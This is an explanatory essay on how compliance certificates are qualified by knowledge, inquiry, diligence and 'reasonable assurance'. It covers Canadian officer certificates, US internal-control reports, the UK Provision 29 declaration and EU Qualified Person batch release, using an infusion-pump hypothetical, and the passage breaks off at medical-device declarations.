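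The readings give different results if the owner asked nobody but a proper inquiry would have found nothing. The owner's claim to have inquired is false, but the owner has not failed to disclose anything that due inquiry would have revealed. The readings also differ if the inquiry was careless. An owner who asked only one new manager can say that an inquiry took place and argue about whether it was "due". Under the definition, the buyer needs to show only that a proper inquiry would have reached the engineer's file.

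The Canadian certificate fits the first reading better, because "having exercised" describes something the officer has already done. The water-permit certificate fits it better still, because "based on my inquiry" refers to conversations that took place. Neither wording by itself treats the signatory as knowing what a better inquiry would have uncovered. If that is the aim, the certificate has to define knowledge that way, or the penalty provision has to cover a signatory who should have known.

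### How much inquiry is enough

Canadian regulators have avoided setting a fixed amount of work. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Companion Policy 52-109CP* (2023), which explains how regulators interpret the certification rule, describes "reasonable" as covering a range of conduct, conclusions and methods. Officers may not change the certificate's wording, but they have considerable freedom in deciding what they need to do before signing it.

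When one commenter asked how much work officers had to do to show that they had properly evaluated their controls, the Canadian Securities Administrators declined to give more guidance because the answer depended on each company's circumstances. The regulators' *Summary of Comments and CSA Responses on the March 2007 Proposed Materials* also records one commenter's worry that smaller companies could not tell what investigation would be reasonable enough to support the due diligence defence in Ontario's scheme for investor lawsuits. The regulators decided to require larger companies to use a recognized framework when designing their financial controls, and expected this to make officers' judgments more consistent.

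Red flags affect how much an officer has to investigate. An officer who claims reasonable diligence has to respond to much weaker signs than the glaring ones that investors needed in *Garfield*. If nothing seems wrong, she may be able to rely on the usual reports from her staff. If she has heard that the battery tests went badly, a reasonable person in her position would ask about the batteries.

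The companion policy also recommends that an officer start with the risks that could lead to a material misstatement and concentrate on those. For the pump maker, the safety claim about its main product would be one of the first things to check. The policy also calls for companies to decide how they will receive, record, evaluate and respond to complaints about their disclosure, including complaints from employees. The engineer might have used such a channel if he had seen the draft report.

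No chief executive can repeat all her staff's work, so diligence has to allow some reliance on other people. Under the companion policy, employees or outside advisers may design the controls under the certifying officers' supervision. The employees need enough knowledge, skill, information and authority for the job, and the officers keep overall responsibility. An officer who has just joined the company must review the existing controls, and make any changes she thinks necessary, before she certifies their design.

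The policy is more specific about financial information from businesses that a company partly owns but may not control. The officers should at least make sure the information arrives on time, check that it follows the right accounting standards, and compare the other business's accounting policies with the company's. They do not have to audit the figures. These steps would catch late or badly prepared accounts, but probably not a competent fraud.

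Sometimes an officer cannot investigate properly. She may exclude from her certification the controls of certain jointly owned businesses to which she lacks enough access, and those of a business the company bought within the past year. The company must then disclose the exclusion and give summary financial information about the business. The full certificate has one paragraph for these exclusions and another for serious weaknesses in the design of financial controls, which the company must describe but need not have fixed. Without these options, an officer in either position would have to refuse to sign or claim more than she could support.

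### Keeping a record

A regulator can also judge an inquiry by the documents it leaves. Unlike a general claim of diligence or a statement about whom the signatory asked, documents let someone else check the basis for the certificate years later. The Ontario Securities Commission advises officers to keep enough documentary evidence to reasonably support what they certify about the design of their controls. They should generally record, for example, the procedures that bring information to their attention in time to decide whether the company must disclose it.

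The advice covers controls, not how officers can prove that they used reasonable diligence in checking the report itself. It would still help in the pump case. If the procedures required the head of testing to send the chief executive a list of unresolved safety results every quarter, an investigator could compare the list with the laboratory's files. A missing list would suggest that nobody had asked. If the list existed but left out the battery test, the investigator would know where the result had stopped being passed on.

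A record can only show what people wrote down. If an executive warns her staff in the corridor not to bring her bad news, there will probably be no record of the conversation, and the quarterly lists may still look complete.

### When the law expects an inquiry anyway

A signatory may have to investigate even if the certificate does not say that she did. *Omnicare* illustrates this with a company that vouches for its legal compliance without consulting a lawyer. Blakes similarly warned that an officer who signed the earlier Canadian certificate could be liable for failing to exercise diligence, although the form did not yet require her to claim that she had.

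An express statement that an inquiry was made still makes a difference. Under *Omnicare*, an investor has to establish that a reasonable reader would have expected a particular kind of inquiry, which depends on the context. If the company has said it made that inquiry, the parties argue instead about whether it did. The statement also matters outside securities law, where a court might not apply *Omnicare*.

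### Scripted questions and paper files

The main objection to inquiry clauses is that they produce paperwork. Lawyers draft a standard list of questions, managers tick the same boxes every quarter, and the signatory files the answers without reading them. They can later prove that an inquiry took place, although nobody learned anything from it.

The Canadian experience offers some support for this worry. One commenter told regulators in 2007 that most Canadian companies had been far less rigorous in certifying the design of their controls than companies subject to the stricter American rules, and that investors would take false comfort from the results. The commenter wanted auditors to check the controls, but the Canadian Securities Administrators replied that an audit would cost more than it was worth.

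Guidance the regulators proposed in 2008 would also have let an officer's assessment of her own work count as sufficient evidence in some circumstances, because she signs the certificate. Her willingness to sign is some evidence that she takes the matter seriously, but it is weak evidence that a control works.

The Canadian Securities Administrators (2009) then reviewed 251 companies' filings for the year ending 31 December 2008, the first year-end under the new certificates. Of these companies, 30% had filings so deficient that they had to refile their certificates, the management discussion that accompanies their accounts, or both. The reviewers were checking matters such as whether companies had used the correct form, so the result shows that many officers signed without getting these basic points right, not that 30% lied about their diligence. Staff expected compliance to improve with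 experience.

But even a routine question can be useful if it reaches someone who knows the answer. If the engineer is asked in writing whether any safety result is still open, he has to disclose the battery test, lie about it or refuse to answer. Each response gives the executive, or a later investigator, useful information. The file can also be used against a careless signatory, because if the engineer discloses the result and the executive signs anyway, his answer is good evidence that she knew.

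Regulators have been wary of encouraging scripts. When a commenter asked for an example of a serious weakness in the design of financial controls, the regulators refused to give one because companies might treat it as a rule. But vague guidance can also lead to scripts, since nervous officers will pay lawyers to write them. Asking a specific person a specific question is probably the best protection against an empty inquiry, although someone has to know enough about the business to choose the person and the question.

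### What the clause catches

The table applies three kinds of inquiry clause to the pump executive. For the water-permit wording, it assumes she certifies the pump's safety after asking the people who manage testing or gather the results. The contract column assumes the agreement defines knowledge to include whatever she would have learned from due inquiry.

| The executive's position | "Having exercised reasonable diligence" | "Based on my inquiry of" particular people | Contract definition of knowledge |
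|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the battery test | False | False | Promise broken |
| Suspected trouble and avoided asking | False | False, because she made no inquiry | Promise broken if due inquiry would have found the test |
| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | False | False if she asked nobody; may be true if she asked only the head of testing | Promise broken |
| Could not have found it that way | True | True | Promise kept |

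A bare knowledge qualifier protects the executive who suspected nothing and never asked, but all three clauses can catch her. They differ most in how easily she can be punished. If the penalty requires knowledge, she can say she did not know about the defect. But under the water-permit wording she has also claimed to have questioned particular people, and she knows she did not. A prosecutor could argue that this part of the certificate was knowingly false, even though her ignorance of the defect was only negligent.

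The same argument is harder to make about "reasonable diligence". The signatory may have honestly thought that reading the draft report was enough. If so, she was wrong about the standard but did not knowingly misstate what she had done. The general wording therefore works better with a penalty for negligence, while a penalty for knowing falsehood needs an inquiry clause specific enough that the signatory cannot be mistaken about whether she complied.

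## "Reasonable assurance" in statements about internal controls

Asking more questions would not have helped the pump executive, because an engineer had filed the battery result under another product. Nobody can honestly promise that such lapses will never happen, but a company can claim "reasonable assurance" that its systems will catch them, a term defined in American securities law.

### Where the phrase comes from

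In the 1970s, the work of the Watergate special prosecutor alerted the SEC to companies making illegal political donations. The SEC investigated and found that undisclosed questionable or illegal payments were widespread in the United States and abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which bans bribery of foreign officials and requires public companies to maintain accounting controls. These controls must give "reasonable assurances" that, for example, staff carry out only the transactions that management has authorised. Congress took the control provisions from an existing auditing standard, according to the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003).

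Section 13(b)(7) of the Securities Exchange Act defines reasonable assurance as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) cites a congressional report that allowed companies to weigh the cost of compliance, among other factors. A prudent owner would not spend $5 million a year on checks that prevent $50,000 of losses, so a company can go without them and still have reasonable assurance. The SEC regards the standard as objective but accepts that companies can reasonably reach different answers.

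Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess their company's internal control over financial reporting every year. The SEC defines this as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise to provide reasonable assurance that the company's financial reporting is reliable and that its published accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles. The definition covers record-keeping, authorisation of spending and protection of assets, but not the efficiency of operations or most legal compliance. Management's report therefore doesn't address whether a product such as a pump is safe. At most, investors can use it to judge whether the accounts are likely to reflect what a defective pump costs the company.

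Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to describe their confidence in their opinion on a company's accounts. Sawyer Assurance's *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019) quotes an American auditing standard that describes it as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". An auditor reaches this level by gathering enough evidence to make the risk of approving materially misstated accounts acceptably low. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its older *AS 1001* attributed the lack of absolute assurance to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud, and its current *AS 1000* keeps reasonable assurance as the auditor's objective.

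An auditor can have reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are right even if the company's internal controls don't provide it. When controls are poor, the auditor can test more transactions directly. Neither definition of reasonable assurance sets a percentage of errors that must be caught, such as 95%.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

When accountants report on other subjects, such as a company's greenhouse-gas emissions, they often follow International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's draft revision, *Proposed ISAE 3000*, kept two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited.

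To give reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. According to Masomo Msingi's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, which reproduces an earlier version of the standard, this allows a conclusion in positive form. In that form, the accountant states that the company prepared its information properly in all material respects.

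For limited assurance, the accountant accepts a higher risk and does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures. The conclusion is worded negatively. Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide* gives the wording as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is materially wrong.

This negative form resembles "to my knowledge", but the accountant must at least have done more than a nominal amount of work before signing.

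The SEC requires managers to say whether their internal controls are effective. Its 2003 release rejected the negative form, a statement that nothing has come to management's attention to suggest that the controls are ineffective.

### What management does before it reports

Management first decides which controls to examine. It asks what could go wrong in the accounts and which errors would be material, including errors from fraud or from senior managers overriding the controls. At the pump company, one risk is that the accounts show a warehouse of defective pumps at full value. Management then identifies the controls that address each risk, but it does not have to document every control in the business. If one year-end check would catch any material error in interest expense, management may not need to look at other controls over interest.

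Management must then gather evidence that these controls work in practice. For a low-risk control, routine monitoring may be enough. For a high-risk one, the SEC expects direct tests, or monitoring by people who are more objective about the control. Employees' assessments of controls they operate themselves are weaker evidence. In a small company, managers may learn enough from their daily work, but in a company with several layers of management they generally won't.

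The SEC also said in 2003 that "inquiry alone generally will not provide an adequate basis" for the assessment. This goes further than the inquiry clauses in water permits, which a signatory can satisfy by questioning the right people. If the head of testing says the list of open safety results is complete, management still has to test whether the process for compiling it works. It must also keep documents that support its conclusion, and measure the controls against a recognised framework. The usual example is the 1992 framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance bodies.

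Management then grades any deficiencies it has found. A deficiency exists if a necessary control is missing, badly designed or not working as designed. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness. The certifying officers already have to report it to the auditors and the audit committee, but it does not have to appear in the public report.

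Several small deficiencies that affect the same figure can add up to a material weakness. But a second control can make up for a faulty one if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Management must consider whether a material weakness exists when certain events occur, including any fraud by senior managers and any restatement of earlier accounts to correct a material error. Management must also ask whether a deficiency might prevent "prudent officials" from concluding that they have reasonable assurance about the company's records. If so, it must treat the deficiency as an indicator of a material weakness.

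### Why one material weakness rules out "effective"

Controls over financial reporting are supposed to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. They do not give that assurance if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through. A single faulty control can create that possibility even if all the others work well, for example when it is the only one that protects the value of the company's stock.

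The threshold for a "material weakness" is lower than the term may suggest. The SEC tied "reasonable possibility" to the accounting terms "reasonably possible" and "probable", which together cover anything more than a remote chance. Even a company with accurate accounts has to report a material weakness if its controls would probably have missed a large mistake.

Management may not write that its controls are "effective except" for a particular weakness, although it may say that they are ineffective for specific reasons. It also can't leave out an area it couldn't examine. If an outside firm processes the company's payments and refuses to let anyone check its controls, management must decide whether that gap is serious enough to make the company's controls ineffective. The conclusion applies only to the last day of the financial year, so a company that fixes a weakness by then can still report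 effective controls.

The SEC's 2003 release is inconsistent about whether management can conclude that controls are effective when it has missed a material weakness. One passage bars that conclusion if there are any material weaknesses. Another bars it only if management "identifies" one, which makes the rule depend on what managers know. A manager who overlooked a weakness after thorough testing might rely on the narrower wording, but one who never ran the tests had no proper basis for the report.

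### "Effective at the reasonable assurance level"

When some companies reported on disclosure controls, the broader set covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, they included a disclaimer that the controls were designed only to provide reasonable assurance. The SEC's staff generally accepted this but asked the companies to add, if true, that their chief executive and chief financial officer had concluded that the controls were effective at that level.

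Without the addition, the companies would have described only what their controls were designed to do, not whether they worked. Other companies wrote that there was "no assurance" that their controls would work in all circumstances, which is true of any control and gives investors no information. The staff asked them to replace this with the same two statements, one about design and the other about effectiveness. A company can therefore use reasonable assurance as the standard for its controls, but it still has to say whether they meet it.

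### The British declaration

The Financial Reporting Council's UK Corporate Governance Code introduced a broader declaration for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. Under Provision 29, a company's board declares in the annual report whether its material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) describes how the change came through the Code as legislation became less likely. PwC's *Provision 29 key questions boards and latest market insights* notes that companies in the relevant listing categories must comply or explain why they have not. The first declarations are due in 2027.

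| | American management report | British declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Controls covered | Controls over financial reporting | All material controls, including operational and compliance controls |
| Consequence of a serious failing at year-end | Management cannot call the controls effective | The board describes the failed control and the action it has taken or proposes |
| Wording | Must say whether controls are effective, without exceptions | No set wording |
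| Outside testing | An auditor reports on the controls, except at many smaller companies | Optional |

Provision 29 does not mention reasonable assurance, so a declaration that says only "our material controls were effective" has no qualifier. However, British boards have more freedom than American managers to decide what their declaration covers. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, but they do not have to publish the list or compare it with anyone else's. A pump maker could include its safety-testing procedure, which an American report on financial controls would normally leave out. If the board decided that the procedure was not material, readers might never learn of that decision.

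The FRC does not require a board to revise its declaration if new information emerges later, and a restatement of the accounts does not invalidate the declaration. The company's auditor reads the declaration and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what the auditor found during the audit. But the FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) confirms that the auditor does not have to test the controls the declaration covers. Even a significant deficiency in the same area does not necessarily contradict the board's declaration.

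Declaring a control ineffective can also create legal risk. Since 2025, a large British organisation has been liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A commentary on Mondaq warns that a company will find it difficult to use this defence if its board has declared a relevant control ineffective. That gives boards a reason to fix their controls before the balance sheet date, but also a reason to describe doubtful ones as effective.

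### Sound controls that miss one error

Suppose the pump company were American and its finance staff relied on the laboratory's list of open safety results to value unsold pumps. Every month, a technician compares the tests performed on each product with the results on file. Auditors have tested this comparison repeatedly and found that it catches missing results. In December, the engineer files the battery result under another product, and the technician misreads the line that would have shown it was missing. The company reports effective controls and values $30 million of pumps at full price. Six months later, somebody finds the result and the company has to restate its accounts.

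The accounts were wrong, but the statement about controls was probably true. The SEC recognises that controls depend on people, who make mistakes. Management does not have to change its earlier conclusion just because the accounts were restated, but it must consider whether what it told investors is now misleading. If the comparison had also failed in several other months, the original conclusion would be much harder to defend.

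At a second company, nobody compared tests with results. Any engineer could have misfiled a result in any month without anyone noticing, so there was already a reasonable possibility of a material error before the battery test. That company's statement was false when management signed it, and would have been false even if every engineer had filed every result correctly.

### Whether the phrase excuses failure

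An investor who lost money on the first company may feel that "reasonable assurance" protected its managers at her expense, because their statement that the controls were effective was still true even though the controls failed. Managers also have considerable discretion over how much testing to do. Before the SEC issued its 2007 guidance, some commenters warned that companies might abuse this discretion to carry out inadequate evaluations.

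The managers could reply that an auditor can check a claim about controls before any harm occurs. An auditor who visited the second company in November could have asked for the monthly comparison and discovered that it did not exist. Disproving a claim that the accounts contain no material error, however, requires finding one.

The Consumer Federation of America and the credit-rating agency Moody's were among those who complained that companies too often disclosed material weaknesses at the same time as restatements, when the warning was of little use. The SEC answered that focusing on the highest risks would lead to earlier disclosure, but it offered no evidence for this prediction.

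British declarations are more open to the criticism because nobody outside the company has to test the controls. Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29* cites a November 2025 FRC review of company reports that predate the provision taking effect. Only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail on what their review of controls had covered or who had conducted it. If boards add a declaration without adding that detail, investors won't be able to tell a company with sound controls from one that hardly tested them.

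## The Qualified Person's unqualified certificate for medicine batches

A report on internal controls covers a company's whole system, whereas the EU's Qualified Person certifies a single batch of medicine.

Suppose a drug company makes a painkiller for the infusion pump in batches of 40,000 vials. Article 48 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every company with a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. Under Article 51, she is responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The marketing authorisation is the official approval to sell the medicine, and it sets out how the company must make the medicine and which tests each batch must pass. She certifies each batch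 in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

### The words of the certificate

The wording comes from an appendix to the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules for how drug makers run their factories, including how they train staff, keep records and test equipment. The Qualified Person certifies that "all the manufacturing stages of this batch of finished product" took place "in full compliance with" those rules. For a batch going to an EU country, she also certifies full compliance with the marketing authorisation there.

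The statement does not refer to what the Qualified Person knows, believes or has looked into. It also has no materiality limit, so it is closer to the "fully complies" wording of section 906 than to the fair-presentation statement in section 302. If one stage did not comply with the rules, the certificate is literally false, even if she could not have known.

The company also cannot sell a batch until the Qualified Person certifies it. Until then, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another approved site, and the manufacturer needs physical or electronic safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, patients never receive the batch. A chief executive who refuses to certify an annual report can warn investors, but only after the company has made or lost the money it reports.

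### Signing for work in three countries

A factory in India makes the painkiller's active substance. A contractor in Italy dissolves it and fills the vials, and the company packs them in Ireland. The Qualified Person works there, so she can't have watched most of the process.

Annex 16 lists only three things that the Qualified Person must ensure personally: that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that nobody has overlooked extra duties under national law, and that the register records the certificate. She is responsible for another 21 points, but trained staff or outside firms may do the work. For example, the test results must meet the specification, and any investigation into the batch must have gone far enough to support certification. She also needs access to audit reports and to a document showing the whole supply chain, preferably as a diagram.

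The European Commission accepts that the Qualified Person will have to rely on the company's quality system for these points, but says she "should have on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Her certificate doesn't mention the quality system, whereas an American officer certifies that she has evaluated her company's controls.

Every manufacturing site in the EU must have a Qualified Person, so she can rely on the one in Italy for the stages done there. That person signs a confirmation that the contractor did its work in full compliance with good manufacturing practice and with the written agreement between the companies. The confirmation has no knowledge qualifier, and the signer takes responsibility for the stages it covers. The two Qualified Persons can share responsibility for the batch if all the parties formally agree on a document that sets out each party's responsibilities,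 including who assesses the effect of any deviation.

Unlike an American chief executive who collects subcertifications, the Irish Qualified Person can formally leave the filling of the vials to her Italian colleague. She must still ensure that the contractor worked under an accepted quality system. The arrangement depends on honest records, because if an operator in Italy enters a false result, both Qualified Persons may sign false statements in good faith.

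For the Indian plant, she relies mainly on an audit, which an outside firm may carry out. Under Annex 16, the audit report should accurately describe every area the auditors examined. She should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and she should know the outcome of any audit with a critical impact on product quality before she certifies the affected batches. But auditors spend only a few days at a plant, so their report is weak evidence of what happened on the night shift that made this delivery.

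The rules require more direct evidence when the medicine itself comes from outside the EU. Unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country, a laboratory in a member state must analyse each batch, measuring at least the amount of every active substance. The company may take the samples abroad, but it must then show that they represent the imported batch, and it must also randomly test samples taken after importation.

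### What happened to "personal knowledge"

The previous version of Annex 16, the European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2001), referred to the Qualified Person's knowledge. It acknowledged that one person usually can't be closely involved in every stage of industrial manufacture. Before relying on others, the Qualified Person had to ensure that the reliance was well founded, "either from personal knowledge" or from confirmation by other Qualified Persons within a quality system that he or she had accepted. For instance, if an outside laboratory tested the batch and no other Qualified Person confirmed the results, the signatory needed personal knowledge of the laboratory and its procedures.

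This did not let Qualified Persons reduce their commitment by knowing less, though it may look like a knowledge qualifier. A Qualified Person who knew too little about a site had to learn more or obtain a confirmation before signing.

One duty in the 2001 version came closer to a real knowledge limit. The Qualified Person had to take into account any other factors relevant to the batch's quality "of which he is aware". This wording suggests he had no duty to search for factors outside the list. The 2015 list has no equivalent. The 2015 version also replaces the phrase "personal knowledge" with a requirement for "detailed knowledge of the steps for which they are taking responsibility".

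The Commission cited the globalisation of supply chains as one reason for the revision. Few people can personally know factories on three continents, so the new wording probably describes more accurately how Qualified Persons work.

### The declaration on active substances

A Qualified Person also signs a separate declaration about the sites that make the active substance. The company submits it with an application for a marketing authorisation, a renewal or certain changes of manufacturer, but not with every batch. In the European Medicines Agency's form, *Qualified Person's declaration concerning GMP compliance of the active substance manufacture* (2014), she declares that manufacture at the listed sites follows good manufacturing practice, that this statement is "based upon an audit", and that the audit's outcome confirms compliance.

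The statement about manufacture has no knowledge qualifier, but it refers to an audit, so regulators can see what it is based on. The form also lists the sites, auditors and dates. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance for the template for the qualified person's declaration concerning GMP compliance* (2014) says the audit should be on-site and normally within the past three years, and that the company should justify an older one. A certificate from government inspectors can support the declaration but can't replace the audit. If an outside firm did the audit, the Qualified Person also declares that she has evaluated the firm.

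The form therefore works much like the American water-permit certificate, which is "based on my inquiry" of particular people. Without an audit, the declaration is false even if the Indian plant follows every rule, and a regulator can show that without visiting India.

Timing may explain why the declaration mentions an audit and the batch certificate does not. The certificate covers finished work that has left records. The declaration describes how a plant operates now, and the plant will keep producing after she signs. The audit may have taken place nearly three years earlier, so regulators need to know how old the evidence is.

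A third form covers medicines made outside the EU for clinical trials. In the European Commission's *Template for the Qualified Person's Declaration Equivalence to EU GMP* (2022), the Qualified Person declares that compliance with equivalent standards "has been verified" and lists the audits. If nobody has audited a site, she must justify this and explain how she "knows" that the site follows the standards. She might cite the manufacturer's documents or a valid certificate from inspectors.

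### A batch with one deviation

If every small departure from procedure prevented certification, factories would have to destroy a lot of good medicine. Annex 16 therefore lets a Qualified Person consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation in the manufacturing process or test methods, as long as the batch meets its registered specifications. The deviation needs a thorough investigation, and the company should correct its root cause. A risk assessment must also show that the potential impact on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

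Suppose the marketing authorisation for the painkiller requires the Italian contractor to mix the solution for 30 to 40 minutes. During one batch the timer fails, and the mixer runs for 52 minutes.

The Qualified Person starts with the test results. The specification allows 95% to 105% of the labelled strength and up to 0.2% of an impurity that forms when the drug breaks down. This batch has 99% of the labelled strength and 0.08% of the impurity, and it passes all the other tests, so she can go on to consider the deviation.

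The contractor replaces a worn part in the timer and finds no other overruns in the mixing logs for earlier batches. Studies from the medicine's development show that the solution does not change measurably even after two hours of mixing. The Qualified Person agrees with the risk assessment that the potential impact is negligible. She also has to consider whether to add the batch to the company's stability programme, which tests stored samples over the medicine's shelf life. She adds it, because nobody has yet stored vials mixed for this long, and then certifies the batch.

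If the impurity had been 0.21%, she would have had to refuse to certify the batch, even if a toxicologist was certain that the extra hundredth of a percentage point was harmless. The trade commentary *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that a Qualified Person has no discretion over a result outside the specification.

She should also refuse if there were no data on longer mixing and the contractor only assumed that it did no harm. For a biological medicine, such as a protein made in living cells, she would need to be more cautious because any change in the process can have unexpected effects. If the contractor decided it preferred 52 minutes, the next overrun would no longer be an unexpected deviation, and the company would probably have to apply for a change to the marketing authorisation.

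The certificate for the 52-minute batch still states "full compliance", although one stage broke the limit in the marketing authorisation. The European Commission's *Annex 16 Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release*, a consultation draft for the 2015 version, stated that a batch with a properly assessed deviation "may be considered to meet the requirements" of its authorisation and of good manufacturing practice. The final version permits certification of such a batch but omits that explanation.

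The most sensible reading is that a company complies fully if it follows the deviation procedure. But someone who sees only the certificate can't tell whether anything went wrong because, unlike the full Canadian officer's certificate, it has no paragraph for disclosing problems.

The Commission also changed the test for deviations. The draft required an assessment that the deviation had no "adverse effect", while under the final version its potential impact must be negligible. This is more realistic, since scientists can rarely rule out every effect. But it also leaves more to the Qualified Person's judgement, so an unqualified certificate can still depend on an opinion.

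### When the certificate is wrong

One stated purpose of batch certification is to make the Qualified Person and the records easy to identify if a batch turns out to be defective. The consequences for the Qualified Person then depend largely on national law.

Article 52 of the current Directive covers enforcement of the Qualified Person's duties. Its successor, Article 154 in the text the Council of the EU agreed for a new Directive, requires member states to ensure that Qualified Persons fulfil their duties, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A member state may suspend a Qualified Person temporarily as soon as administrative or disciplinary proceedings against her begin, before anyone has decided whether she failed in her duties. The suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so she may be unable to keep certifying for another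 company.

Article 154 leaves it to national law to define any criminal offence, set the fault standard and specify when a Qualified Person must pay damages. The same false certificate could therefore have different consequences in Italy and Ireland.

An injured patient is more likely to seek compensation from the companies. An article on packaging in the Council of the EU text treats holders of manufacturing authorisations as producers under the EU's product-liability directive. Under that directive, a patient has to prove that the medicine was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was at fault or that the certificate was false.

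The threat of suspension can also help a Qualified Person resist pressure. She often works for the company whose batch she is judging, and refusing a batch can cost it a lot of money. The risk of losing her right to practise gives her a personal reason to refuse that her managers will understand. The new text also requires the manufacturer to give her the necessary resources and access. If she is replaced unexpectedly, the regulator must be told immediately, which makes it harder to remove her quietly for refusing to sign.

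### What the 2026 reform changes

The Council formally adopted the EU's pharmaceutical reform on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026). The European Parliament approved it on 25 November, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european* (2026). The new Directive enters into force 20 days after publication. An earlier CaleaEuropeana.ro report, *Pachetul farmaceutic al UE, aproape de adoptarea finală* (2026), gives a general deadline of 24 months after entry into force for the new rules to apply.

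Under the reform, a Qualified Person must still certify in a register, with no knowledge qualifier, that each batch satisfies the law. At least one Qualified Person must live and work in the EU. Article 48 of the current Directive does not specify this, although the European Medicines Agency already interpreted the law as requiring one in the European Economic Area. The conditions for qualifying move to an annex, and *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says they "do not bring a real relief".

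The main addition concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which a central site oversees smaller sites that carry out some steps, for instance close to the patient. The central site's Qualified Person must supervise the smaller sites and audit them regularly, including through periodic visits. She must also confirm in writing that the company has verified their compliance. The law makes these audits one of her own duties, whereas Annex 16 made it easy to rely on other people's audits. The company must give her resources in proportion to the number of sites and their activity.

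The reform also gives the European Medicines Agency the job of drawing up manufacturing-practice guidelines, in agreement with the Commission. Any new wording of the certificate will therefore probably come from the Agency.

### Certifying compliance without certifying safety

A Qualified Person may be able to sign without a qualifier because she does not claim that the medicine is safe. Annex 16 gives ultimate responsibility for its safety, quality and efficacy to the company that holds the marketing authorisation. If a painkiller turns out to cause heart failure in one patient in 5,000, the certificate for a correctly made batch is still true.

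By the time the Qualified Person signs, regulators have weighed the medicine's benefits and risks and approved limits that a laboratory can test. She can compare an impurity of 0.08% with a limit of 0.2%. The executive who certified that her pump had "no serious safety defect" had no such limits, so she had to decide for herself which hazards to consider and how bad a defect had to be to count as serious. The Commission's consultation draft described the Qualified Person as certifying the batch "as being suitable for release", which could have implied a broader judgement, but the final version omitted those words.

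However, the certificate is broader than this comparison suggests. It covers every stage at every site, and good manufacturing practice includes a lot of conduct that testing the finished vials can't detect. Suppose four of the 40,000 vials contain bacteria. A laboratory that tests 20 vials chosen at random has about a 0.2% chance of picking at least one of the four. Patients therefore rely on the filling line having worked properly, which the Qualified Person knows mostly from other people's records.

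The Qualified Person can honestly sign for all this partly because what she certifies is narrow, but also because the rules establish whose work she may rely on and how to handle small deviations. If a company copied the certification sentence without those rules, its signatory would have to guess how much to check.

Governments can also test some medicines themselves. Under the new Directive, a member state may require samples from each batch of a live vaccine, for example, and have an official laboratory examine them before release.

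Because the certificate is worded narrowly, it can be true even when the medicine is unsafe. If the specification omits a dangerous impurity because nobody knew to look for it, every batch can pass and be truthfully certified. A patient who hears that a professional has certified the medicine may reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the professional has vouched for its safety.

### A skipped filter test

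Suppose a technician in Italy skips testing a filter that keeps bacteria out of the vials but writes "pass" in the batch record. The Qualified Person in Ireland then certifies the batch.

| The Qualified Person's position | Batch certificate | Whether she did what Annex 16 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the technician had skipped the test | False | No |
| Suspected it and avoided asking | False | No, because she had reason to doubt the record |
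| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | False | Probably not, for example if an audit report she never read had warned of invented results |
| Could not have found it that way | False | Probably, if she had good grounds to trust the contractor's quality system and the Italian confirmation |

The certificate is false in all four cases, but whether she deserves punishment is hardest to decide in the last. The Directive makes her responsible for ensuring that each batch complies, and on a strict reading she failed. But Annex 16 accepts that she has to rely on other people, and she did so with good reason. If a country punished her, Qualified Persons would have a reason to reject sound batches whenever they could not check every record themselves. Punishing only those who knew the certificate was false, however, would let off the Qualified Person who never read the audit report.

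## Medical-device declarations in the EU, Canada and the United States

A Qualified Person compares each batch of medicine with limits that regulators have already approved, but a company that designs a medical device often has to decide for itself whether the design meets the law, and then vouch for that conclusion. If the infusion-pump company wants to sell its pump in the European Union, Canada and the United States, it signs a different statement in each market, even though the engineer's battery result is the same in all three.

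### The EU declaration of conformity

In the EU, a company draws up a declaration of conformity for its device. Article 19 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires the declaration to state that the Regulation's requirements "have been fulfilled" for the device. The statement has no knowledge qualifier or inquiry clause, so if a battery fault makes a pump fail the Regulation's safety requirements, the declaration is false even if nobody at the company knew about the fault.

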